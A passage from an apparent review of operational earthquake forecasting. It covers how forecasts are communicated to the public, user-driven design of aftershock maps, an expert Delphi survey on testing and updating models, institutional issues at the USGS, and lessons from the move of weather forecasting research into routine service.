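| Magnitude 7 or larger on the San Andreas fault, normal week | 0.017% | 17 | 99,983 |
| Above magnitude 5.5 near L'Aquila, days before the 2009 earthquake | 0.1% | 100 | 99,900 |
| Magnitude 7 or larger on the San Andreas fault, week of the 2016 swarm (highest estimate) | 1% | 1,000 | 99,000 |

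Comparing the first and last rows shows that the chance rose about sixtyfold but stayed small. A probability gain alone does not show that the chance is still small, and a percentage without the normal value does not show how much the chance rose. The format improved people's understanding of low percentages, but that does not mean it would improve their decisions. Someone who understands that 99,900 places out of 100,000 would have no earthquake may reasonably do nothing.

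In 2022, the Italian researchers Savadori, Ronzani and colleagues, including two members of the Civil Protection Department, ran a randomised experiment on whether it helps to compare the low probability of an earthquake with that of a more familiar event. In *Communicating risks*, Dryhurst and Freeman (2022) suggest comparing like with like. In their research on Covid-19, people found it helpful to compare their own risk of dying with that of older people, younger people or people with an existing illness. For earthquakes, this would mean comparing the current chance in a town with the chance in cities that the reader knows to have high or low hazard. They offered this as an idea for discussion, with arguments for and against it.

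Italy has tested how to word its earthquake forecast, but its residents do not receive it. According to Mizrahi and colleagues, a website with explanations for lay people was almost ready in 2024 but was not open to the public.

Users disagree about how much of a forecast's uncertainty they want to see. In the 2016 workshops, one member of the public was happy with a single approximate number, while another wanted a range "to know how much they don't know". Participants agreed that they would distrust a number that looked too precise.

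McBride and colleagues found, in research that Wein and colleagues cite, that the media rarely reported the lower end of a range of probabilities. For the 2016 Salton Sea swarm, that would mean reporting the 1% and leaving out the 0.03%. After the 2018 Anchorage earthquake, the media more often reported the full range for the expected number of aftershocks. A range of counts, such as "between 2 and 10", may be easier to report than a range of percentages, because a range of percentages expresses uncertainty about a probability.

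Maps have the same problem. *Effective uncertainty visualization for aftershock forecast maps* describes a preregistered online experiment that compared three ways of mapping the number of aftershocks expected in the week after an imaginary earthquake. The first put a map of the uncertainty beside the forecast map, the second made the colours more transparent where the forecast was less certain, and the third showed separate maps of the lower and upper bounds. Wein and colleagues conclude from Schneider's research that people with or without technical training can understand a forecast's uncertainty.

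### Why users asked for maps of shaking

In March 2015, American scientists met for four days at a USGS centre in Fort Collins, Colorado, to think up uses for earthquake forecasts and agree on a prioritised list of products, according to SCEC's *2015 Potential Uses of OEF Meeting* (2015). One use that Field and colleagues reported from this work was in hospitals, which could postpone elective surgery and high-risk treatment until the chance of aftershocks had fallen.

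Field and Milner then worked out products that a computer could generate automatically for their imagined Hayward fault earthquake, which closely resembles the one in the USGS planning scenario HayWired. They thought users might be particularly interested in probability gains, because some hazard is always present. Stakeholders generally agreed that forecasts could be useful, but this did not settle which products to build, because Field and Milner thought a product's value could be judged only in a specific use. In New Zealand, for example, GNS had already mapped how much more likely than normal strong shaking had become after the Kaikōura earthquake, measured against the requirements of the building code. The map informed the rule on securing brick facades. It was useful because officials had to compare places to choose which cities the rule should cover.

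By 2017, the USGS had held two such meetings with emergency managers, first responders, utilities, insurers and others. The agency's outside advisers, the National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council, summarised the users' requests in their *Letter Report to the USGS Earthquake Hazards Program* (2017). Users wanted forecasts quickly after moderate and large earthquakes, as statements and as maps showing the hazard. Like Jordan's commission, the council recommended publishing forecasts continuously, even when no earthquake had prompted them. Users may think about forecasts only after an earthquake, and so may not ask for continuous ones. The council attributed delays in building the system to the lack of steady funding for a programmer.

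In 2023, a larger team ran workshops in the United States, Mexico and El Salvador. The participants came from about a dozen professional groups, including emergency managers, civil engineers, operators of critical infrastructure, search and rescue teams, journalists and public health officials. In small groups, they worked on real decisions they would face at different times after a damaging earthquake, and said what information they would need and how they wanted it presented. This exercise came closer to Field and Milner's specific uses than an open discussion would have.

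Schneider, Wein and colleagues (2023) reported in *Visual Communication of Aftershock Forecasts Based on User Needs* that many users needed maps of shaking. Their full study, *Meet the people where they are* (2025), found that people in every profession and country often asked for these maps, even when they had very different uses for them. Needs varied more between professions than between countries, so an engineer in San Salvador may want much the same product as an engineer in Los Angeles, but a different one from a local emergency manager.

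The request makes sense for anyone responsible for a particular building or district. The American table gives the chance of a magnitude 5 aftershock anywhere in a wide area, but damage depends on how hard the ground shakes at a given site.

The finding fed into the template that the USGS uses for earthquakes abroad, which includes a map of the chance of shaking of intensity VI or more on the Modified Mercalli scale, which the agency calls strong shaking. The 2023 study had included a one-week map of the same quantity for the El Mayor–Cucapah earthquake. Mizrahi and colleagues, several of whom work on the American forecasts, write that the international product emphasises the needs of emergency managers and search and rescue teams, and cite the workshops. In 2024, the USGS sent these forecasts to aid workers, rescue teams and American embassies, and made the numbers public only if the country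 concerned asked, so people living near the earthquake might never see the map. The public page for earthquakes in the United States had no map of expected shaking, although American users had been asking for one since at least 2017.

### Two kinds of map

A request for a map of shaking leaves most of the design open. In *Prototyping Earthquake Aftershock Forecast Maps Based on User Needs*, Schneider and Artigas (2024) turned users' requests into specific design choices. Some of these requests conflict, so one map cannot satisfy them all. Some users wanted the colours of existing earthquake maps, while others wanted shades of red to signal danger. Some wanted eight levels of shaking and others only three. Some also asked for fault lines, earlier aftershocks, the worst case, or a caption on what the shaking does to buildings.

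One type of prototype, the probability map, shows the chance of intensity VI or more at each place. The other shows the level of shaking that has a 10% chance of being exceeded. Under the cost–loss rule, the second type suits users who would act at a probability of about 10%. Most of the cheap measures that Douglas and Azarbakht priced are worth taking at probabilities below 1%, so people considering them need to know about stronger, less likely shaking than the second type shows. The probability map would serve them better, provided that its lowest colour did not cover everything from 0% to 5%.

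*A prototype of an interactive viewer for aftershock forecast maps* (Artigas, Schneider and Wein, 2024) describes a viewer designed to let users choose what they see. They can switch between the two kinds of map and between the next day, week and month, change the colours, add layers and download the result for use offline. *Centering Users When Designing Earthquake and Aftershock Products* (McBride and Schneider, 2025) reports that by April 2025 the team had also designed products around three categories of use. The fixed maps are still needed because a viewer with many settings suits an analyst at a desk better than a rescuer in a damaged street.

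Colleagues at the USGS and partner institutions reviewed the prototypes in four sessions between June 2023 and June 2024. Schneider and Artigas planned to take the prototypes back to the workshop participants afterwards. They also planned an experiment in which people would use the maps for tasks based on common decisions, to test whether people do best with the maps they asked for.

The workshops have influenced how scientists score forecasts as well as how they draw them. In their test of the American system's settings, Schneider and colleagues counted how often forecasts were too high and how often they were too low, because rescuers and engineers fear opposite errors. They plan to present the results to each group in terms of the decisions it makes.

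### Layers, scenarios and the 2025 guide

People who have just lived through a damaging earthquake may struggle to concentrate or take in new information, while an engineer may need a full table at the same moment. Communication researchers recommend a layered format, which puts the simplest message first and lets readers go into as much detail as they need.

In July 2025, the USGS drafted *The U.S. Geological Survey's Guide to Communicating Aftershock Forecasts*, which advises other countries' science agencies and communicators on how to use its forecasts and explains the layers on its own pages. Every page begins with a banner containing advice to be ready for more earthquakes, instructions for when the shaking starts, and a note that a forecast is not a precise prediction. The chart, commentary and table come below the banner. Radio stations can read out the commentary when the power and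 the internet are down.

Many cells in the guide's table give the chance of at least one earthquake. Where more than one is likely, the cell gives the expected number instead. This avoids a column of figures above 99%, but a hurried reader could easily confuse a probability in one cell with an expected number in the next.

The guide also gives advice by audience. First responders tend to want technical information with less sympathy, journalists mostly use the text, and people in the affected area need short, compassionate messages first. Many languages use the same word for "forecast" and "prediction", so communicators working in those languages need to explain the difference every time. When someone misquotes a forecast as a prediction, the USGS suggests replying that nobody has yet scientifically predicted the exact time, place and magnitude of an earthquake.

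Forecasts can also include scenarios for people who prefer a description to a table. The October 2016 workshops tested three for Canterbury. The most likely, at 70%, was that no aftershock would reach magnitude 6 within the year. A larger aftershock had a chance of 27% or less, and an earthquake similar to or much larger than the first earthquake had a 3% chance. The researchers wrote these scenarios only for the study, and the 27% was far above the 6% that GNS had forecast in October 2015 for an earthquake of magnitude 6.0 to 6.9 within a year.

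Several people thought three was a good number of scenarios, and emergency managers liked words such as "unlikely" beside the percentages. They pointed out that such words depend on the period covered and should mean the same for every hazard. The main problem was that some participants read the scenarios as three unrelated forecasts, which could lead a reader to conclude that all three will happen, or none. One emergency manager suggested a single sentence covering the whole range. Others asked about tsunamis, damage to buildings and what they should do in each case, which the scenarios did not cover.

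A month later, scientists issued scenarios for the Kaikōura earthquake. The American guide now states that one of its three scenarios must occur, the point the Canterbury readers had missed. But its definitions still overlap. The "most likely" scenario has only aftershocks smaller than the first earthquake, and the "less likely" one includes an earthquake slightly smaller than the first, so a magnitude 6.8 aftershock of a magnitude 7.0 earthquake would fit both. The Kaikōura scenarios of January 2017 did not overlap because their boundaries were fixed magnitudes, and their probabilities added up to 100%.

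### Anxiety, lost visitors and false calm

Forecasts can make people anxious, which is one of several harms, found or suspected by researchers, that Mizrahi and colleagues list. In Canterbury, some people coped by seeking information and others by avoiding it because it upset them. The same forecast can therefore calm one member of a household and distress another. The layered format helps a little, since someone who wants no numbers can stop after the first line.

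It is hard to tell how much of the anxiety comes from the forecast. Participants in the 2016 workshops described flashbacks and badly distressed hospital staff, but these were reactions to the earthquake. To isolate the forecast's effect, researchers would have to compare people who had seen the forecast with people who had felt the same shaking but had not seen it.

The evidence on tourism is thinner. Mizrahi and colleagues report users' concern that forecasts may hurt the industry if people think the risk is too high and put off their trips. Neither their paper nor the Japanese survey on the Nankai advisory measured such a loss.

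Misreading can also lead people to do too little. People who compare earthquake forecasts with weather forecasts expect an exact time and place. Those who came through the first earthquake without damage may assume they will come through the next one too, and pay less attention to forecasts. Official silence lets amateur predictions fill the gap, as they did at L'Aquila. In Canterbury, the published numbers seem to have helped counter such predictions. An emergency manager at the 2016 workshops compared GNS favourably with a rival forecaster because "we have the experience of watching the forecast come true". The earlier Canterbury study had also found that people were reassured when the number of aftershocks fell within the forecast range, so Mizrahi and colleagues recommend printing observed counts beside forecast ranges.

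### What people say and what they do

At the workshops in three countries, professionals said what they wanted. In the Kaikōura survey, agency staff reported what they had done or considered doing, and the wording experiments measured how people understood a number. None of these studies followed users through an earthquake to compare their decisions with the forecast they had.

What people say they want can be a poor guide to what they will use. Participants in the 2016 workshops wanted regular forecasts, yet none had looked for the one GNS already published. Some said they would have looked if the earthquake had done more damage. Emergency managers reported that the February earthquake, more than five years into the sequence, toppled bookcases in practically every house in one Christchurch cul-de-sac. It is unclear whether residents knew about the risk but had never got round to securing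 their furniture, or had stopped thinking about it. A clearer forecast would help only in the second case.

Media coverage is the closest this research comes to observing behaviour. After the Anchorage earthquake, researchers counted what journalists published and found that local outlets referred to the USGS forecasts for five months. Becker and colleagues are also tracking how well people in Canterbury prepared before, during and after the earthquake sequence there. They ask about trust in local, community and media organisations but not in scientists, so it is hard to tell from the results whether trust in the forecasters affected how well people prepared.

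Measuring the effect of a forecast on behaviour would take a much larger study than any of these. After the Nankai advisory of 2024, 8.1% of respondents said they had checked their furniture. Researchers would need about 3,200 people in each of two groups to have a good chance of detecting whether better wording raised that share from 8% to 10%. They would also need an earthquake, two prepared versions of the forecast, and an agency willing to give half the public the version it expected to work less well.

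## What forecasters disagree on: approving, updating and replacing models

Agencies can learn from users how to present a forecast, but they rely on forecasters when deciding which model should produce it, how much testing the model needs first, and when to change or retire it. Forecasters disagree about several of these decisions.

In March and April 2023, Leila Mizrahi, Irina Dallo and Lorena Kuratle of the Swiss Seismological Service put the questions to a group of specialists in a Delphi study, in which experts rate statements anonymously, discuss the ones they disagree on, and then rate revised versions. Mizrahi and colleagues analysed the answers in their 2024 review.

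### Twenty experts and a 70% threshold

Twenty people from Germany, Italy, New Zealand, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States answered the first survey. Seventeen attended an online workshop on 5 April, and seventeen, not necessarily the same people, answered the second survey. They ranged from doctoral students to emeritus professors. They rated most statements from 1 (strong disagreement) to 7 (strong agreement). The researchers counted 6 and 7 as agreement, 1 and 2 as disagreement, and 3 to 5 as undecided, and declared a consensus when at least 70% of answers fell into one of these groups.

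In a group of only 20, each person accounts for five percentage points, so a statement with 65% support missed consensus by one vote. Anyone who chose 5 counted as undecided, even though that score leans towards agreement.

The group does not represent seismologists in general. All its members lived in countries with seismic hazard programmes. The researchers sought participants elsewhere, but people in many regions declined because they were not working on operational forecasting. The study therefore lacks the views of researchers in more vulnerable regions.

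The experts also agreed more often about communication than about models and tests, although they rated their own expertise in communication lower (a median of 4 out of 7, against 6). Mizrahi and colleagues suspect that people hold fewer firm positions on subjects they have less experience with. The statements about communication may also have been easier to accept, since few people would oppose explaining what the numbers mean.

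### Agreement on paper and in practice

The firmest agreement concerned records and openness. Existing services follow the advice unevenly:

| Recommendation | Experts agreeing | Italy | New Zealand | United States (domestic service) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive every forecast | 100% | Yes | Yes, but poorly organised | Yes |
| Keep testing models in service | 95% | Yes, including all issued forecasts | Models yes, issued forecasts no | Selected sequences |
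| Open the archive to the public | 90% | No | Old news items only | Yes |
| Publish the source code | 80% | No | Some models | Yes |

The American column does not include UCERF3-ETAS, the fault-based Californian model that the USGS runs on demand. The agency does not routinely archive its forecasts, so outsiders cannot score the numbers that advisers saw.

Most of the experts (74%) would call a model ready for use once a third party such as CSEP had tested it, and 70% would not call it ready if only its developers trusted it. Most (80%) were undecided on whether approval by users would be enough.

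More than 80% of the experts chose ETAS when asked for one simple model to serve as many users as possible. Every expert was undecided about whether the Reasenberg–Jones model is suited to forecasting, although the USGS had used it for public forecasts since 1989. The experts also thought that models should account for aftershocks of aftershocks for any user. To save computing time, INGV's system in Italy includes those triggered by aftershocks that have already happened, but not those that future aftershocks might trigger.

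### No agreed pass mark

The experts disagreed on whether forecasters should collectively define the minimum tests a model must pass before anyone uses it. SCEC's *2017 UCERF Workshop* (2017) had already included a session on "Necessary and Sufficient Tests for OEF Models" six years earlier.

Supporters of a minimum want a way to rule out models that are too far from reality, whatever their purpose. Without a minimum, an agency could choose the tests that its own model happens to pass. Opponents can point to California, where many models that would have been useful for most decisions failed the number test, and the vague EBEL-C passed a spatial test that the far more informative HKJ failed. Mizrahi and colleagues suggest that nobody has yet devised a meaningful test that every sensible model can pass.

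A rule would also need details that the survey left open. One expert asked whether a model should pass the number test every day, over the long term, or 90% of the time. Even a perfect model would fail a daily test at the 5% level on up to about 18 days a year. For each CSEP consistency test, at most 45% of the experts would make passing it a strict requirement.

Comparison with a benchmark model had more support. Of the 12 or 13 people who said what would influence them as reviewers of a journal article, 79% rated it important. But researchers use different benchmarks, and no two operational services have ever run the same implementation of the same model, so a good result in one country is hard to apply to another.

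Some of the disagreement was about wording. In the first survey, 70% of the experts thought a pseudo-prospective test necessary and 65% a prospective one. When the second survey replaced "necessary" with "recommended", support rose to 93% and 73%. More experts favored running these tests than wanted to block a forecast that lacked them.

### How an American council handled ETAS

In the United States, the USGS decides such questions with advice from a standing council. According to USGS's *National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council (NEPEC)*, the council dates from 1980 and advises on predictions, operational forecasting and the research behind them. Its eleven members include Nicholas van der Elst, who works on the USGS's ETAS forecasts, and Maximilian Werner, who tests models with CSEP.

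In its December 2015 *Recommendations from NEPEC on operational earthquake forecasting*, the council said it was convinced that some version of ETAS would improve on the Reasenberg–Jones model. Before the agency switched, however, the council wanted to see test results, well-developed code that ran satisfactorily, and a demonstration that ETAS performed better. It did not set a pass mark or name a CSEP test.

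By October 2017 the USGS had done enough testing to impress NEPEC with the science, but the council advised the agency to finish its automatic system with the older Reasenberg–Jones model. Waiting for the ETAS software "would derail progress with the operational part", which had proved harder than expected. Once ETAS was ready, the agency could swap it in with little effort and keep the old model for comparison. The nationwide service began in 2018 with Reasenberg–Jones.

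Running ETAS unattended is hard for a mathematical reason as well as a practical one. Suppose each earthquake directly triggers n others on average. Those trigger n² more, and so on, so one earthquake leads to a total of

1 + n + n² + … = 1/(1 − n)

earthquakes, counting itself. If n is 0.9, the total is 10. If n is 0.95, the total is 20, so a small error in fitting doubles the forecast. If n reaches 1, the sum has no limit and the simulated sequence may never die out. A researcher would notice and refit the model. An automatic server has to avoid such values by itself, within minutes, using an incomplete catalogue.

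The council was more lenient with UCERF3-ETAS. It recognised that the model's main claim, a higher chance of rare large earthquakes near major faults, is hard to test, but thought the model was probably more accurate. It therefore endorsed using the model case by case after significant earthquakes, but considered an automatic version neither realistic nor desirable in the short term. The lighter standard makes some sense, because experts interpret an on-demand model's results before they reach the public. But it also means that the less tested model is used in discussions of the earthquakes that would do the most damage.

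In September 2020, a potentially hazardous swarm began near the southern end of the San Andreas fault, and the USGS needed the council's advice on which published models it could use for swarms. The USGS called a telephone meeting and invoked an exemption from the usual public notice. Jordan's commission had hoped agencies would avoid choosing a method while earthquakes were under way.

### Waiting for tests or serving people now

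The hybrids in California give the strongest reason to wait before adopting a new model. They performed better than HKJ on past earthquakes, but a service that had adopted the three most promising ones in 2011 would have given the public worse forecasts for a decade. Public mistakes, like Japan's at Kumamoto, also reduce trust, and a better model does not automatically restore it.

Those who would go ahead reply that a strict rule can mean waiting forever. Switzerland has so few large earthquakes that pseudo-prospective tests on them cannot give statistically meaningful results. Its seismologists plan to test their ETAS models on small earthquakes, add retrospective tests, and archive the forecasts once the service is running so that they can test them prospectively later. People still make decisions when they have no forecast, and some of the experts would accept an untested or imperfect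 model rather than tell people little or nothing about an aftershock sequence.

Forecasters have often used models before testing them fully. UCERF3-ETAS came out in 2017, and SCEC's *Operational aftershock forecasting during the Ridgecrest sequence* (2020) describes the 2019 Ridgecrest earthquakes as its first significant real-world use. The first evaluation on earthquakes outside the data used to build the model came later, as did many operational improvements. If the developers had waited for that evaluation before using the model, they would have learned of some of the problems they fixed much later, or not at all.

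How long to test a new model before publishing it depends on what people would have in the meantime. If an agency already publishes a reasonable forecast, a delay deprives users only of the difference between the two models, which is often too small to change a decision. The new model can then run unpublished until it has a track record. If there is no forecast, users lose the whole benefit during a delay, and a simple formula with wide ranges that reflect its uncertainty is probably better than nothing. This argument applies to well-understood models of aftershock decay. It is much weaker for a new method that is supposed to predict large earthquakes, because a false alarm could do more harm than having no forecast.

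### Freezing a model or updating it

A test result applies only to the version of a model that was tested. If forecasters adjust the model after every miss, its record covers a series of different versions, and nobody can tell from it how well the current one will do. This is why CSEP froze the code of the models it was testing.

Updating can also make forecasts worse. INGV recalibrated its models daily during the L'Aquila sequence of 2009 and the Emilia sequence of 2012. In both cases the models forecast too many earthquakes as the sequence faded, probably because the large amount of early data outweighed the later data showing the decline.

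But a model that is never updated can be badly out of date. In Puerto Rico, van der Elst and colleagues found that the model's parameters did not stay constant. Sequences within a single tectonic setting also differ in productivity by about a factor of ten, so a Reasenberg–Jones forecast that never adjusts will often be far off. ETAS needs less adjustment because every new aftershock raises its forecast rate. The first survey asked about all models together, which may explain why the answers were so scattered. In that survey, 63% of respondents supported updating during a sequence and 45% supported regular recalibration on the newest data. Only 16% wanted forecasters to calibrate a model once and change it only after testing the change.

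Sometimes an agency has to update its models. GeoNet plans to introduce a new magnitude scale, and GNS will have to re-estimate the parameters of its models to match. If, for example, the new scale lowered magnitudes by 0.2 on average, New Zealand's b-value of 1.11 implies that the catalogue would show 40% fewer earthquakes above any fixed magnitude, even though the actual seismicity had not changed.

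The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because forecasters can fix the rule for updating a model in advance and let its parameters change. STEP worked this way in California, where its parameters were adjusted automatically to each earthquake cluster inside CSEP's sealed testing system, and it received a valid prospective score. Human intervention is harder to test because nobody can specify in advance what an analyst will decide. In the second survey, 75% agreed that an agency may update an approved model's parameters as new data arrive, and the same share agreed that it must not move the model to another region without testing it again.

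### Replacing a model or adding to an ensemble

Just over half of the experts (53%) were undecided about whether a new model with a positive information gain over the one in service could replace it. The case for replacement is that users would otherwise keep receiving forecasts known to be worse. However, most of the evidence for a gain comes from small earthquakes, the gain may be due to chance, and a slightly better model may be slower or less reliable to run.

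Some experts would add new models to an ensemble, weighted by performance, and never replace the old ones. In 2017 NEPEC also encouraged the USGS to take steps towards formal ensembles, because credible models were likely to give different probabilities. An ensemble lets forecasters use an unconventional model without basing the whole forecast on it. Mizrahi and colleagues expect that regular updates to the weights would quickly reduce the influence of a poor model.

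How quickly the weights change depends on the rule for setting them. Italy's rule gives nearly equal weights even after 15 years of scores, while a rule that weights models by their likelihood reacts much faster. Suppose two models start with equal weights, and the better one gains an average of 0.1 in log-likelihood per earthquake over the other, with a standard deviation of 1. After 22 earthquakes, the better model would typically have 90% of the weight. But in about a third of cases the worse model would be ahead by chance, so a fast rule sometimes promotes poor models.

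Ensembles need human judgement as well. GNS's experts chose the form of New Zealand's hybrid model subjectively, guided by test results. Later research has cast doubt on some of its long-term components, including the idea that measured rates of ground deformation match where earthquakes occur over several decades. GNS expects to re-evaluate the whole combination. Each component also needs somebody who understands its code, so a service with few staff may do better with one well-maintained model.

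### One forecast for everyone or several

The experts disagreed on whether users should influence how forecasters build and test a model. One was "confused by the idea" that a model's scientific ingredients should depend on users, and wanted them chosen for accuracy. Another thought that "politics, culture, economics, and user preferences are just as important".

The first expert has a good argument, since a more accurate forecast harms nobody and engineers and mayors face the same earthquakes. A single forecast also avoids contradictions. NEPEC worried about how the public would react if the USGS published an ETAS forecast and then a UCERF3-ETAS forecast with a much higher chance of a very large aftershock. It suggested publishing ranges, which would help if they overlapped. It also saw a risk that the USGS and California's own earthquake council would interpret the same fault-based forecast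 differently and issue competing official messages.

Agencies, however, have limited money and must choose what to improve. An owner worried about one building needs fine spatial detail, while a national relief agency may only need a regional total. The score used to choose a model also matters, because different scores favour users with different thresholds for action, as in the Italian comparison.

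The survey offers some evidence that separate models are unnecessary. When forecasters marked which ingredients mattered for each group of users, no ingredient was marked by at least 70% of them for one group and by 30% or fewer for another. But they were guessing at users' needs, and in a similar exercise on what to publish, they judged no piece of information unimportant for anyone.

In 2017, NEPEC proposed a workable division in which the agency would run one continuous national forecast and calculate the shaking it implies, and stakeholders would make their own products from it. The experts also accepted that the smallest magnitude to include should depend on how vulnerable the region's buildings are (75%) and on what users want (71%). An agency can meet both requests with the same simulated catalogues. It would need a separate model only when a user's question depends on something the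 shared model leaves out, such as the chance that a particular fault will break.

### Open or restricted forecasts

Most of the experts (82%) thought that agencies should ideally communicate forecasts to society all the time. NEPEC had already recommended this, partly because a forecast that starts only after a large earthquake gives no information during a swarm like the one before L'Aquila. People who see the forecast in quiet weeks also learn what a normal value looks like. Continuous publication also lets users apply their own thresholds, which differ and which an official deciding for them cannot know.

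Those who defend restricting forecasts are mainly those who carry the responsibility. Officials who receive a forecast privately can check it, add advice and avoid a public dispute between agencies. Scientists in Italy also face an unclear law and remember the trial. In the survey, 84% named unwilling governments or politicians as a key challenge. Of the 13 who answered a question about the law, 62% thought the lack of a legal basis could be an obstacle. Only 45% rejected the idea that forecasts are too uncertain to act on, so the experts had limited confidence in their own product.

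Legal protection may therefore do more for openness than a better model would. When NEPEC considered a proposed expert council for Cascadia, the subduction zone off the Pacific Northwest, one advantage of making it a subcommittee of NEPEC was that its members would have access to legal immunity if their advice had a bad outcome. But the extra layer of administration could delay urgent messages. Authority can also be unclear without any threat of prosecution. In California, the USGS defers to the state on earthquake advisories under a semi-formal agreement that, by 2017, had worked at least nine times and caused difficulties twice.

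The 2017 letter pointed out that American forecasting did not handle Cascadia's slow slip and tremor well. The 16 July 2026 agenda of CEPEC (2026), California's council, still listed a request from NEPEC for help developing a forecast and advisory framework for the region.

### Who looks after a model once the paper is out

Researchers get credit for publishing a model, but a service needs someone to keep the model running. The USGS project that Jordan and colleagues took part in was meant to produce a working system for California and a set of peer-reviewed papers. The papers appeared between 2016 and 2018. At a USGS meeting in 2021, Kevin Milner, one of the developers of UCERF3-ETAS, called the result "operational-ish", partly because running the model still took manual work.

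NEPEC, which had blamed delays in the wider service on unsteady funding for a programmer, warned that the service could not be built or run without a commitment to IT staff. It declined to say how forecasting should rank against the agency's other work. The Scientific Earthquake Studies Advisory Committee (SESAC) had already cautioned that money was fixed and that forecasting should respond to users' needs. In its strategy for 2024 to 2033, the USGS lists forecasting among six priorities, along with its early warning system, for which Congress has provided additional funding. HSToday's *USGS makes progress on early warning system for earthquakes* reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the earthquake programme analyse its staffing gaps.

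Staffing then got worse. In July 2025, the committee discussed six months of departures, the loss of IT staff who had worked inside the earthquake programme, and a lack of recruitment for postdoctoral fellowships (SESAC, 2025). The USGS had earlier used a postdoctoral post to look for its next generation of aftershock forecasts. The committee also regretted the loss of social scientists, who would run the next user studies, and asked whether the science centres should "let things fail" instead of expecting staff to take on extra duties. The closure of the US Agency for International Development threatened the route through which American aftershock forecasts had reached rescue teams abroad.

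The approval system lapsed for a while. The USGS lists no meeting of NEPEC after September 2021, and in July 2025 the council's chair was still reporting on efforts to find members. The council is active again, and Blanpied and Arrowsmith (2026), in *NEPEC*, name machine learning in forecasting as one of its current subjects. It will have to judge neural networks that have no prospective record, while what counts as enough testing is still an open question.

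Testing centres need upkeep as well. GNS was reviving New Zealand's in 2024, after it had produced ten years of results. The USGS and the Swiss service both publish their code, which spreads some of the burden because a second team that runs a model will find faults its developers missed. NEPEC also argued for continuous forecasting because staff maintain a system better if it produces results all the time. The American server starts up after moderate earthquakes as well as large ones, but it does so far less often for magnitude 7 sequences, which need the longest simulations and are most likely to require analysts to step in.

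## How weather and epidemic forecasting move research into service

Weather forecasting has long been short of people to turn research code into a service and keep it running, and often nobody has that job. The US National Research Council's *From Research to Operations in Weather Satellites and Numerical Weather Prediction* (2000) called the gap between a research result and a routine service the "valley of death".

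The board examined the Environmental Modeling Center, which develops and runs computer models for the US National Weather Service. The centre did not have enough computing power to run a new model alongside the one in service, and it had given nobody clear responsibility for bringing research into use. Only 47% of its staff funding came from its regular budget, and the rest was temporary money from funders whose aims could differ from the centre's. The Weather Service had been similarly slow to adopt satellite data. It began to use the data routinely more than a decade after the first satellite launch, and its computer models did not use them for another five years.

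The board recommended a testing facility with its own computers, permanent funding for essential staff, and a named owner for the transition. If no new money came, it wanted the government to move some from research. Three years later, a second group still described the links between research and operations as "relatively ineffective" in the National Research Council's *Satellite Observations of the Earth's Environment* (2003).

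### Readiness levels

The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the Weather Service's parent agency, now tracks each project on a scale of nine readiness levels. According to the handbook from NOAA (2022), the agency adapted the scale from NASA and dropped the word "technology" because much of what it produces is not technology. The levels run roughly as follows:

| Level | What the project has reached |
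|---|---|
| 1–2 | Basic research, then applied research |
| 3 | Proof of concept |
| 4–6 | Successful trials, first in a laboratory and then in conditions closer to real use |
| 7 | A prototype mature enough to test in an operational setting |
| 8 | A finished system that works for its users, with training and approval complete |
| 9 | Routine use |

Under the definitions NOAA (2023) uses for space weather, a project reaches a level only when it has met every requirement of that level. Managers can use the scale to see where a project has stalled. The scale measures maturity, so a mediocre model with good documentation can reach level 9.

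*Development of a Human–Machine Mix for Forecasting Severe Convective Events* (Karstens, Correia and colleagues, 2018) places the valley of death between levels 3 and 7. At level 3, a developer has shown that an idea works, usually on past data and while running the tool personally. To reach level 7, the tool has to work for a tired forecaster who is tracking several storms at once.

### Testbeds: trying tools on working forecasters

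NOAA's Hazardous Weather Testbed in Norman, Oklahoma, lets forecasters try experimental tools in conditions close to those of a real shift. Karstens and colleagues tested a replacement for the American storm warning there each spring from 2014 to 2017. The existing warning marks an area on a map and has changed little in about 65 years. The replacement would attach a frequently updated probability to each storm.

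Thirty forecasters and 27 emergency managers took part over the four years, and broadcasters joined in the last two. On each of the first four days of a session, the forecasters worked on one live storm and one archived storm replayed as if it were live. The emergency managers received the trial forecasts and made simulated decisions, such as whether to sound the sirens. Participants thought aloud as they worked and then discussed the session in focus groups. The software also recorded what the forecasters did.

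The team changed the design after each round. In 2015 the emergency managers received only probabilities. Their written plans tie actions to official warnings, so they tried to work out when a warning would have applied. In 2016 the team brought warnings back and let forecasters choose the probability threshold that set the edge of the warned area. Their choices varied widely, and a high threshold could produce a small area where the warning did not take effect until some minutes after the forecaster issued it. In 2017 the team removed the choice and drew the warning around the whole area at risk.

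A testbed is good at finding faults like these, which no accuracy score would have revealed. It provides much weaker evidence about the public, since the decisions were simulated and the participants few. It also doesn't make the whole move from research to service quick. The National Weather Service plans to introduce continuously updated thunderstorm and tornado warnings in late 2027 (Smith, 2026, *National Weather Service plans to launch severe weather warning system late 2027*), ten years after the last of the four rounds.

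### A request from forecasters that changed a tool

ProbSevere, a system that NOAA developed with the University of Wisconsin–Madison, combines radar, satellite, lightning and weather-model data to estimate the chance that a thunderstorm will turn severe within the next hour. The first version gave a single probability for any kind of severe weather. Cintineo, Pavolonis and colleagues (2020) report in *NOAA ProbSevere v2.0* that forecasters in trials between 2013 and 2016 asked for a separate model for each hazard. One trial took place at 52 forecast offices in 2016, according to *Evaluating the ProbSevere Model*.

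The second version has one model for large hail, one for damaging wind and one for tornadoes. Each model starts with the share of past storms that produced the hazard and updates it with Bayes' rule:

P(hazard | F) = P(hazard) · P(F₁ | hazard) · P(F₂ | hazard) · … / P(F)

F₁, F₂ and so on are the storm's measurements, such as its lightning rate. Suppose 2% of storms produce large hail. A storm has one feature that is 10 times as common in hail storms as in others, and another that is 5 times as common. The odds of large hail rise from 1 in 49 to about 50 in 49, so the probability is about 50%. This calculation assumes that the two features are independent. If the second adds no information beyond the first, the probability is only about 17%. Cintineo and colleagues found that using too many related measurements made the probabilities too extreme, so they tried to use no more than one measurement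 of each kind.

They also kept an overall probability, set to the highest of the three. The three probabilities concern different hazards, unlike the rates that New Zealand's earthquake hybrid compares, so the chance of at least one hazard can never be lower than the highest probability. This simple rule scored better than more complicated ones.

The second version had a higher critical success index (hits divided by the sum of hits, misses and false alarms) than the first for all three hazards. It also used data from a newer satellite, so the gain may not come entirely from separating the hazards. It returned to the testbed from 2017 to 2019 and entered Weather Service operations in October 2020, according to ACT-IAC's *The Development of ProbSevere v3*. The change forecasters requested therefore took between four and seven years to reach routine use. The developers at CIMSS, the university's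 satellite institute, have since stopped supporting the second version and direct users to the third.

### A machine-learning model alongside a physics-based one

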